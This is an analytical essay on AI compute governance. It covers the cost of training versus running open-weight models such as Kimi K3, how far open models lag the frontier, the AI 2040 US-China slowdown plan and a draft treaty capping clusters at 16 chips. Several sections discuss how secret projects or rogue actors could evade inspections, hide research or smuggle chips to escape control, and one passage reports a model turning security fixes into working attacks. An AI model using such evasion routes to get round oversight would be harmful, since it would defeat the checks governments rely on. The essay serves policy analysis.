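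The compute needed to train K3 depends on how much text Moonshot used. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the earlier model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI's compute estimate for its successor, K2.5, implies about 30 trillion. If K3 also took 30 trillion, training it required about 6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 13 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

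Adapting K3 takes far less compute. The company Applied Compute trained it further as a coding agent for one difficult task, and Feng and Bertoncini (2026) report in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that the 50 training steps took at most a day. They don't give the number of chips. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 21 Nvidia B300s, so the table assumes 128 of these chips to leave room for everything else.

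Sixteen chips are enough to run K3. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page reported running the model on 16 H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s but have more memory. The 16 chips together generated about 147 tokens a second while handling 54 requests at once.

| Task | Chips | Time | FLOP | Cost at $2 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train K3 | 6,000 H100s | 90 days | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | $26 million |
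| Adapt it to one task | 128 B300s (about 290 H100-equivalents) | 1 day | 10²² | $14,000 |
| Run one copy | 16 H200s | 1 day | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | $770 |

The first two rows could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but that hardly matters because the costs differ more than a thousandfold. The Diffusion Framework limits small orders to 1,700 H100s a year. Training K3 on that many chips would take more than ten months, but the same chips could run about a hundred copies of it as soon as someone installed them.

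Smaller models also need far more chips for training than for running, though the difference is smaller. The developers of A.X K2, a South Korean model that uses 33 billion parameters for each token, planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200s, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). A single server with eight of those chips could probably run the finished model.

Many organisations can run a private copy, but it is expensive for what it produces. At the speed in the user's report, a private copy of K3 costs about $60 per million tokens, while the cheapest host sells Ergo's output for $2.70 per million. Part of the difference is that Ergo uses only 55 billion parameters for each token, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026). Most of it comes from scale, because a large host can serve many more requests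 at once on the same chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for commercial use of K3, according to the hosting company Northflank. Most people therefore have good reason to use a host, and those who run their own copy tend to care a lot about privacy or control.

### Learning from outputs and training across sites

Published models also make distillation harder to notice. A follower that wants to train on a closed model's outputs has to send requests to the model's developer, who can notice an unusual number of requests and refuse them. A government then has one company to ask about such customers. With an open-weight model, the follower can produce all the outputs on its own chips.

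Training a small model on a larger model's output takes little compute. Suppose a developer has K3 generate a trillion tokens and trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP and training the small model takes 6 × 10²², which together come to less than 3% of the European threshold, even if regulators count K3's compute. The small model wouldn't match K3 in general, but it might come close on the tasks its developer cared about.

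Developers can also spread one training run over several data centres that exchange results over long-distance links. This slows the run and takes skilled engineers, so it suits well-funded organisations better than hobbyists. It doesn't reduce the FLOP in the run, so a training compute threshold still applies. A rule that relies on finding very large sites could miss the run, unless it counts linked sites together, as the American export rule of November 2026 does. Inspectors would then have more buildings to visit, but the number of developers would stay the same. Publishing the weights increases the number of both buildings and developers, and copies of a published model don't need to be linked.

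### How far open-weight models trail

The usual way to measure the lag is to count the days between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. Among older releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

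| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, at release | 2 months |
| Raschka | K3.1 Pro on the same index, on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model on its capabilities index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | The same, with a stricter test for catching up | 6 months |
| Raschka | Ergo on the Progress Index, at release | 6 months |

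Other estimates of the lag are higher. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete.

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they are measured at different times. K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days within a month, although its score stayed the same, because no better open-weight model appeared. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, which therefore gives a higher figure than measuring it only on release days.

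The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Because its scores are uncertain, Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

The measured lag probably depends most on the choice of tests. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Amazon measured K3.1 Pro at 77.9%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2%. On a set of very long tasks that Amazon keeps private, K3.1 Pro got 13.1% and Fable 5.2 got 72.6%. Amazon has an interest in these results, since Ergo came first among the open-weight models on its private tests, but Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Developers may tune them more heavily to the public ones. Long tasks are also closer to AI research than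 short ones, so the public scores may understate the lag that matters for takeoff.

Even so, K3.1 Pro was at most six and a half months behind on Amazon's long tasks when its weights were published. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 7.3% and came out in April 2026.

Trends also depend on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months for the best open models of 2026. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin extended the trend on that index and projected that the lag would reach zero on December 3. He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

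All of these figures leave out models that laboratories haven't released. If a laboratory uses its best model internally for three months before selling it, a published lag of four months means an actual lag of seven.

### The lag in a fast and a slow takeoff

Suppose the lag stays the same throughout takeoff. The table shows how far open-weight models have got when the leading laboratory finishes.

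| Lag | Takeoff of six months | Takeoff of three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Halfway through | 92% of the way |
| 4 months | A third of the way | 89% |
| 6 months | Just starting | 83% |
| 9 months | Three months from starting | 75% |

These percentages understate the difference in capability. If takeoff multiplies effective compute a thousandfold at a steady rate and open-weight models lag by four months, the leading models have 100 times as much effective compute as open-weight models in the six-month takeoff and 2.2 times as much in the three-year one.

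In a fast takeoff, publishers of open weights would probably also fall further behind the leading developer, because they can't distil unreleased models and the leader's AI researchers speed up only the leader's own work. If the leader made three years of progress in six months while the publishers continued at the old pace, they would match the leader's final model about 34 months after the leader finished it.

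If open-weight models lag by four months, one that matches human researchers would appear two months before the end of a six-month takeoff. Anyone with 16 chips could then run an AI researcher. But at 50 tokens a second per copy, 16 chips support only about three copies of a model like K3, while a tenth of OpenAI's fleet could run over a million copies of a similarly sized model. Small users would be unlikely to affect who wins, though they could still misuse the model.

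In a three-year takeoff, such a model would appear with 32 months left. That is long enough for large companies and governments to build data centres around it and for open-weight developers to use it in their own research. A compute rule that covered only developers of closed models would then miss a large share of the actors close to the frontier.

### What Moonshot left out of K3.1 Pro

Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its K3.1 Pro model before publishing it. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that the company announced the reduction when it introduced the model. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

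No law seems to have required this cut, and it shows that a developer can give up some capability and still have the leading open-weight model. But even after the cut, K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored only 33% on the same test. General programming skill carries over to hacking, so leaving out specialised material can remove only part of the ability.

A developer of a closed model can add filters, monitor customers and correct mistakes after release. A developer that publishes weights has to get the model right before release, because others can train it further. If adapting a model of this size costs around $14,000, a determined group might restore some of what Moonshot removed, so the removal probably works better against casual misuse than against such a group.

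### The case for openness

Many people use open-weight models for things that no large laboratory would bother to offer. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava leaf disease on phones without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and released its weights, data and code. Most of these models are far too small to affect takeoff, so a sensible compute rule would exempt them.

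Large open-weight models also have advantages. Amazon's customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. Competition between hosts keeps prices down, and outside researchers can examine a model directly instead of relying on its developer. A downloaded model also keeps working if a government or company withdraws access, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Countries that were in the middle group of the Diffusion Framework might value that highly.

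Another argument for publishing model weights is that it limits how much power one laboratory can gain during takeoff. This argument is serious in a slow takeoff, where open-weight models stay close behind the leading models, but weaker in a fast one, where they may be too far behind to limit that power.

### Where to apply the rules

Some people would regulate developers only before release. A developer would test its model, including versions it had trained further to see what a misuser could achieve, and publish the weights if the results were acceptable. This approach would cover few parties. If each model took one person-year to assess, the eight in Amazon's comparison would take eight people a year. But regulators would get only one chance to intervene. A recall doesn't delete downloaded copies, and new tools may make a model more dangerous than it was when tested.

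Rules on large hosts continue to work after a developer releases its weights. Governments could require hosts above a certain size to know their customers, refuse dangerous requests and report very heavy use. Nine companies offered Ergo, which is few enough to oversee, and most use would probably go through companies like them because large hosts can charge less. These rules are suited to preventing someone from running a huge number of AI researchers unnoticed. They do little about a group that needs only one copy to plan an attack, since it can rent 16 chips and run the model itself.

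A stricter option is to forbid developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of capability. *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to slow takeoff, includes a limit on open weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban alone would have achieved little, because the best open-weight model is Chinese and, by Raschka's measure, Ergo is about three months behind it.

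A limit on publishing model weights fails as soon as one capable developer ignores it. Suppose each developer able to build the dangerous model has a 5% chance per year of publishing it. With two such developers, the chance that at least one publishes it during a six-month takeoff is about 5%. With 20 developers over three years, it is 95%. A limit on publication is therefore much more promising in a fast takeoff, provided it is already law when takeoff starts. In a slow takeoff, it mainly delays publication, and governments would need agreements with every country that hosts a capable developer.

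People who favour investing in resilience would rather prepare for the spread of dangerous capabilities than try to stop it. They want governments and companies to fix software faster, screen orders for dangerous biological materials and improve defences against disease. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. Shipping updates sooner would reduce that danger whoever runs the model, so nobody would have to find or count the model's users.

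Resilience and limits on publication can support each other. If the best closed models can find a weakness four months before open-weight models can, defenders with access to the closed models have four months to fix it. Delaying publication would lengthen that period without permanently banning open weights. Four months may be enough to repair a browser, but not to replace old equipment in hospitals or build vaccine factories. Defenders could spend years on that work during a slow takeoff, while capabilities spread, but they would have to finish most of it before a fast takeoff began.

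## A plan for the United States and China to slow takeoff

Governments could give defenders more time by slowing takeoff. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed story in which the United States and China agree to do this. In the story, the agreement delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people in almost every field, from 2030 to 2040.

The group recommends this course but doesn't predict it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, the group gives something like the plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he considers the alternatives worse.

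Governments usually have to design compute rules without knowing how fast takeoff will be. Under this plan, the United States and China would instead choose a slow takeoff. That would bring more firms and countries near the frontier, and the rules would have to cover all of them.

### From declared chips to a pause

Under the plan, the two governments first take joint control of new chips. They order the few companies that design or make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and both governments take part in the audits, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander wrote parts of the plan.

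Next, they locate existing chips. Very large data centres are hard to hide, and investigators can trace most other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. The group estimates that these methods would find 98.5% of existing chips.

Owners then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other country's auditors can inspect them. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and later equipment perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists some of the technology that engineers still have to develop, including retrofits that would let a data centre run finished models but not train new ones.

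A data centre's purpose determines what it may do. Data centres that serve customers keep their customers' work private, at least in principle, while those that train models publish logs of their activity, including each model's design and the methods used to make it safe. Each government regulates its own companies but can see what the other's companies are doing and object.

In the story, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it, because testing a model before release would no longer show what it might learn to do afterwards. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other and bargain, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

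Under the plan, companies publish their methods but not the weights of new advanced models. From the early 2030s, both governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, they stop raising it at about the level of top human experts. They use a vast number of AIs at that level to work out how to make smarter ones safe, and raise the ceiling again only in 2040. The pause could last longer if they still didn't know how to make smarter AIs safe.

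Developers can keep making copies of existing AIs during the pause, so the economy grows extremely fast. Governments limit this growth to about one doubling a year with another compute rule, which caps chips and robots through tradable permits.

The plan has to start early. In the story, the monitoring infrastructure isn't ready until 2030. A six-month takeoff that began in 2029 could be over before then, so the governments would have to halt AI development while they built the infrastructure, and the story does begin with a temporary shutdown.

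### Why more developers reach the frontier

In an ordinary slow takeoff, followers reach the level the leaders were at a few years earlier, but by then the leaders have moved on. A ceiling stops the leaders from advancing, so followers can catch up. In the earlier example, 58 developers could train the dangerous model after three years. If governments had set the ceiling at that model's level, all 58 would be at the frontier. Under Plan A, they might get there sooner because the leaders would have to publish their methods.

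The authors want this to happen. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he fears a world in which one to three companies take most jobs and choose the values of their AI in secret. A slight bias in a chatbot that millions of voters consult could swing an election without anyone noticing, and an army of robots under one command could eventually win a civil war. He thinks such abuses are much less likely if many companies in many countries have equally good AI and everyone can see how they trained it.

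Other countries would join the agreement in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. According to Astral Codex Ten, their participation isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. That assumption seems much less safe after ten years in which anyone could read the leaders' research.

More developers also mean more work for regulators. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader imagines an American agency with 200 staff facing this problem. An Indian company publishes an incomplete paper about a technique that makes its AI subtly smarter. The agency is already handling complaints about European and Brazilian models, and other companies copy the technique before it makes headway on the case. The reader doubts that such a system could slow progress more than twofold.

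Hiring enough auditors would probably be easier than getting dozens of national regulators to agree on what counts as dangerous before everyone had adopted it. At eight auditors per company, as in the earlier illustration, 58 companies would need 464 auditors. Even if an agency could at most double its staff each year, it would reach that number in about 15 months.

The same reader would rather destroy a large share of the world's AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. Governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas, and rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years. The group replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a bigger advantage if nobody else had advanced AI.

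### What the missing chips could do

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. If governments had traced 98.5% of them, 300,000 would have been missing, about half as many as SpaceXAI was using at the time. At 40% of their peak speed, the missing chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days, or one of 10²⁷ FLOP in just over three months. Under the same assumptions as before, they could instead run about three million copies of an AI researcher.

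No single country would have had all 300,000, since Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% to each country's chips separately. But the number of chips in the world is growing quickly. The AI Futures Project assumes the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and that China's secret project will have about 500,000. If China then had a tenth of the world's compute, roughly its recent share, the remaining 1.5% of its chips would be 300,000. The group's assumption of 500,000 is therefore somewhat more cautious than its tracing estimate requires.

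About half of the 200 million would go to AI research, which is 200 times the secret project's compute. A company with a fifth of that research compute would have 40 times as much as the secret project. By Greenblatt's formula, if AI did all the research, the secret project would need 40 years to do what that company could do in one.

The group's own estimate for a secret project to reach superintelligence is much shorter, though still more than a decade. This is likely in part because the project could copy published research. The group's members disagreed about how to model this and remain quite uncertain. Another reader pointed out that most of the hidden chips might fail after about five years, and auditors would control the factories that make replacements.

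The 98.5% seems ambitious because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there. That implies a total of about 2 million, of which inspectors could have missed only 1.5%, or 30,000. Even if they had found every legal chip, they would have needed to find more than 95% of the smuggled ones. Customer records help less with smuggled chips, because the buyer on record isn't the one who ends up with them.

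If China had 20 million H100-equivalents by 2029, those 660,000 would be only 3.3% of the total, but still more than twice what the group expects to go missing. Kokotajlo thinks smuggling could prevent a deal. China's government may not know where all the chips are, in which case it couldn't prove that it was complying even if it wanted to. He favors either properly enforcing the American export controls or repealing them.

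The plan leaves out some compute. Kokotajlo estimates that about 1% of the compute useful for AI progress is outside large data centres, for instance in laptops and small companies' servers. He thinks governments can ignore it because rapid progress on so little compute is very hard.

### What a secret project gains by waiting

A secret project can't easily get more chips, but its chips become more useful as methods improve. The table shows how many chips using the methods known at the start would match 300,000 hidden chips using the latest methods.

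| Efficiency gain per year | After 6 months | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 370,000 | 1 million | 17 million |
| 2× | 420,000 | 2.4 million | 310 million |
| 3× | 520,000 | 8.1 million | 18 billion |

In a six-month takeoff, the hidden chips gain little at any of these rates. Over ten years, they grow to equal most of the world's 2025 compute at the lowest rate and far exceed it at the others.

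Open developers benefit from the same methods as a secret project and also get new chips, so the secret project falls further behind while they keep advancing. When they pause, it can start to catch up, and nothing forces it to stop at the ceiling. The missing 1.5% therefore matters most in the years when the plan requires everyone else to pause.

The AI Futures Project wants most progress before the pause to come from more compute rather than better algorithms, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Where regulators allow better methods, they would favour ones that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or techniques that work only at large scale.

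The group also expects the publication rule to slow the search for new algorithms, because companies have less reason to look for discoveries they can't keep secret. One commenter disagreed, arguing that researchers like to publish and companies would still gain from being first. Another reported that Romeo Dean, a member of the group, had accepted on a podcast that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation.

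A harsher critic would forbid researchers to share advanced ideas, for fear that someone will publish a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. This critic would also place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader replied that both governments would then learn of any such method, and each could use it in secret. The group added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. If modest hardware were enough, the plan would fail with or without publication, because its inspectors don't look for small clusters.

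The group thinks the danger from secret projects will have mostly passed by 2040. It expects governments to have reliable lie detectors by then, as well as AI auditors that can check a site without revealing its other secrets. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists both as technologies to accelerate, so the plan relies on tools that nobody has built yet.

### Keeping anyone from breaking away

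The caps on research compute that the same group proposed for American companies in August are meant to restrain a few leaders. Under Plan A, many companies soon catch up with the leaders, so the rule's main purpose becomes stopping any one company from racing ahead alone. It therefore has to cover every company that has enough chips and can read everyone else's research, including companies so far behind that a cap on leaders could leave them out.

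A collapse of the agreement would be dangerous too, because the world would have many more chips than when the agreement began. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 but might be only a month away by 2033. He proposes letting each side destroy the other's new chips if the deal breaks down, which he calls mutually assured compute destruction.

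Engineers could design chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. The two countries could also build their new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, for example. If the deal collapsed, each could seize the other's sites with less risk of a world war than if it had to bomb them on the rival's own territory. The host countries would also have a role in the agreement, and Kokotajlo suggests they could ask for part ownership of the data centres in return.

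Destroying the chips would return compute to roughly its old level, but everyone would still know the published methods. One reader feared that a collapse would leave dozens of laboratories able to build superintelligence, up from one or two before. Destroying the chips would slow all of them without reducing their number.

### Whether the two governments would agree

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic doubts that China would see a need for such an agreement. The United States is perhaps eight months ahead in AI, but China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. Chinese leaders may not believe that eight months could be decisive. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind usually does.

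Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't currently take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously, and that they expect time to favour them. They might change their minds after more incidents, or if they realise that America's compute will keep it ahead. He tentatively guesses that the United States is less likely than China to end up wanting a deal. One reader of the plan noted another obstacle, that an agreement could make ordinary Chinese people much richer but reduce the power of the leaders who would have to sign it.

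Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that better verification can't solve this problem. China would want access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved the American lead as containment. Both governments might accept the same terms if neither was confident of winning, but in a fast takeoff that uncertainty could be brief.

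Thorbecke reported in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (September 2026) that the American and Chinese governments planned to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

Signing would also be risky because the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. The critic who doubted China's interest considers this the plan's biggest gap. Each country could cripple the other's economy, yet in the 2031 example the two leaders settle a dispute by threatening each other until one gives way. Trade agreements usually have rules that limit what the stronger side can demand.

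Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks openness and the threat of destruction would be an improvement even without a better design. In the interview, he compared the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly although their governments didn't trust each other. That comparison is less helpful once many countries are near the frontier. According to the critic, neither power would let other countries outvote it, and two countries voting alone could easily deadlock.

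### Cheating on the agreement

One reader argued that fear of AI would lead both countries to choose a lower ceiling, but that each could still gain by secretly going above it. Another replied that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when they could gain by cheating. The second reader also put the chance that spies would discover a secret project at more than 70%, at least if both countries had shown they were serious by destroying their chip factories.

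The threat to destroy chips may not deter cheating very well. The critic points out that experts would probably disagree about whether a rival had begun a dangerous takeoff, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. A country might also use its power over the other's chips for unrelated reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China could gain an advantage by destroying both countries' chips.

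Small violations are even harder to deter. One reader expects countries to cheat in ways too minor or too deniable to provoke retaliation, for example by hiding forbidden research inside permitted work. The plan sets precise targets for accounting for compute, such as 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of it, but gives no comparable figure for how much research someone could hide on chips that inspectors already monitor.

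The plan does not assume that the agreement will last forever. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades. The plan therefore aims to finish the safety work within a decade or two. If the agreement lasted only two years and a six-month takeoff followed, the takeoff would end two and a half years after the signing instead of six months. But the extra developers and published methods would remain.

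### Surveillance of AI use

Inspectors need to know what chips are doing, and by the 2030s people might use AI for almost everything. The critic warns that governments could use the monitoring equipment to read nearly all of this activity. The plan reserves some compute for services that keep no record of what users ask, but it caps fully private use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with 100 billion for use without that protection, a ratio of one to a million. At the speed one user reported for Kimi K3, 100,000 chips could handle about 340,000 requests at once.

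The ban on new open-weight models would remove the main alternative for a company that wants privacy, which is to run an advanced model on its own servers. The critic compares open weights to strong encryption, which protects everyone even if few people use it, because governments can't treat the few who do as suspects.

Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would probably be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. He also said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of private use.

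Both concessions would make secret projects harder to stop. If developers could publish weights, a secret project would get finished models as well as ideas, and could spend all its chips on improving those models. More private computing would give secret projects more places to hide research, unless auditors could confirm, without reading what customers wrote, that a chip was only serving customers.

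## A draft treaty that reaches clusters of 16 chips

The AI 2040 plan would let AI improve up to a shared ceiling and would not cover the small share of compute outside large data centres. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter agreement because they fear that superintelligence built with today's methods would wipe out humanity. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a full draft treaty to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades.

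The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must let officials review its code and data, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Anyone who keeps more than 16 H100-equivalents together must put them in a monitored facility.

The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. Changing a model substantially takes enough compute that inspectors might notice.

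At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million and one of 10²² FLOP about $14,000. The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's, and those laws don't forbid the runs they cover. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level.

Many developers would also need permission. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, and the treaty's threshold for approval is ten times lower. The staffing still looks manageable, because about 43 full-time inspectors could handle 1,000 runs a year if each run took two inspectors one week.

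### Why 16 chips

Sixteen H100s, each running at 40% of a peak 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second together. They reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which shortens these times to about a week and two years. Under either set of assumptions, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could cross the 10²² approval threshold unnoticed within weeks but would need years to reach the 10²⁴ ban.

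The 16-chip limit is also a compromise between safety and what inspectors can find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many, and smaller clusters would be very hard to find. The draft acknowledges that the limit might have to drop to eight.

Owners could try to get around the limit by linking many small groups of chips. A hundred groups of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they worked together without losing any speed. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, have fast links or work on the same job. It also restricts research into training across scattered sites.

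The limit covers memory as well as speed. A cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s, needs monitoring even if it is slower. The 16 H200s on which one user ran Kimi K3 would therefore need monitoring. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model such as Mistral's Large 4 would take up 500 gigabytes and could still run without monitoring. Under the treaty, people could thus run many open-weight models freely at home or at work, but not the largest ones.

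### Why the draft restricts research

Because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, Scher and colleagues want a wide safety margin. Better algorithms would shrink that margin. In the earlier example of a capability that first needs 10²⁷ FLOP, a ban at 10²⁴ would keep it out of reach for just over six years if efficiency tripled every year, which is too short for a halt meant to last decades.

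The table shows how long 16 unmonitored chips would need to train a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

| Efficiency gain per year | At the start | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 5 years | 2.9 years | 10 months |
| 1.5× | 5 years | 18 months | 1 month |
| 3× | 5 years | 2 months | 44 minutes |

If research kept producing threefold gains each year, the 16-chip limit would restrict little after three years. Even if the treaty slowed the gains to 1.5-fold a year, governments would have to lower the limit well before the end of a long halt.

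Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A new approach to AI might need so few chips that counting them would no longer help.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts research on faster AI chips and ways to make them, since more efficient chips are easier to hide. Researchers could still develop AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, and the treaty's technical body could let them exceed the training limits.

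To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff. Eleven interviewers could see each of them for half a day once a year, and about 150 could do the same for the estimated 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. The harder problem is that interviews might miss a few people secretly working on a new approach with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that such small efforts would be hard to detect.

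The 2025 draft treated controls on training as enough because existing models didn't seem able to do much AI research. It warned that if models that could do so appeared before a treaty was in place, governments would also have to control how people run them, which is more invasive. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such models now exist. A treaty signed today would probably need to limit AI research by finished models too, as the audit proposals for American laboratories would.

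### How other proposals change the number of sites

The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would make at most 1.25 million groups of 16. The real number of sites is much lower because most chips are in large data centres. Even if every owner except the five largest split its chips into groups of 16, those groups would fill only about 360,000 sites.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give thresholds. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Both also require a licence for clusters above a speed equivalent to about 100 H100s in *A Narrow Path* and 1,000 in *Keep the Future Human*.

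The last column below uses a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It counts data centres by electrical power, at about one kilowatt per H100. Most of those data centres contain few or no AI chips.

| Supervision starts at | Proposal | Most sites that 20 million H100-equivalents could fill | Data centres of at least that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | None, shown for comparison | 2,000 | 335 to 1,325 |
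| 1,000 H100s | *Keep the Future Human* | 20,000 | No direct estimate |
| 100 H100s | *A Narrow Path* | 200,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 16 H100s | The 2025 draft treaty | 1.25 million | Unknown |

The fourth proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP without setting a cluster size. About 800 H100s could reach that total in a year, so inspectors would still need to know about clusters of several hundred chips.

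*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also cap computing speed, at the equivalent of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s respectively. If those limits apply to whole sites, owners would have to spread 20 million H100-equivalents over at least 2,000 sites under the first and 200 under the second. Smaller sites are less useful to a government that breaks the agreement, but inspectors have more of them to visit. The 2025 draft instead gathers chips into fewer places.

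A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP might be low enough for a takeoff of a few months, but in a slow takeoff, followers would be able to work below that threshold within a few years. The lower thresholds are more useful in a slow takeoff, but governments would have to find clusters that look ordinary from outside.

### How governments would phase it in

According to the draft, the politics will probably take longer than the inspections. In its suggested sequence, the United States and China first issue joint declarations and start tracking chips. They then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. Next, they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full treaty takes effect only after these steps.

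From that day, governments would register the largest clusters first. The last column of the table assumes 40% use.

| Clusters above | Deadline | Time the cluster needs for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 29 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 9.5 months |
| 16 | Year 2 | 5 years |

The draft is inconsistent about how long states have to consolidate the smallest clusters. The treaty text allows 120 days for every covered cluster, but the detailed schedule allows two years for the smallest.

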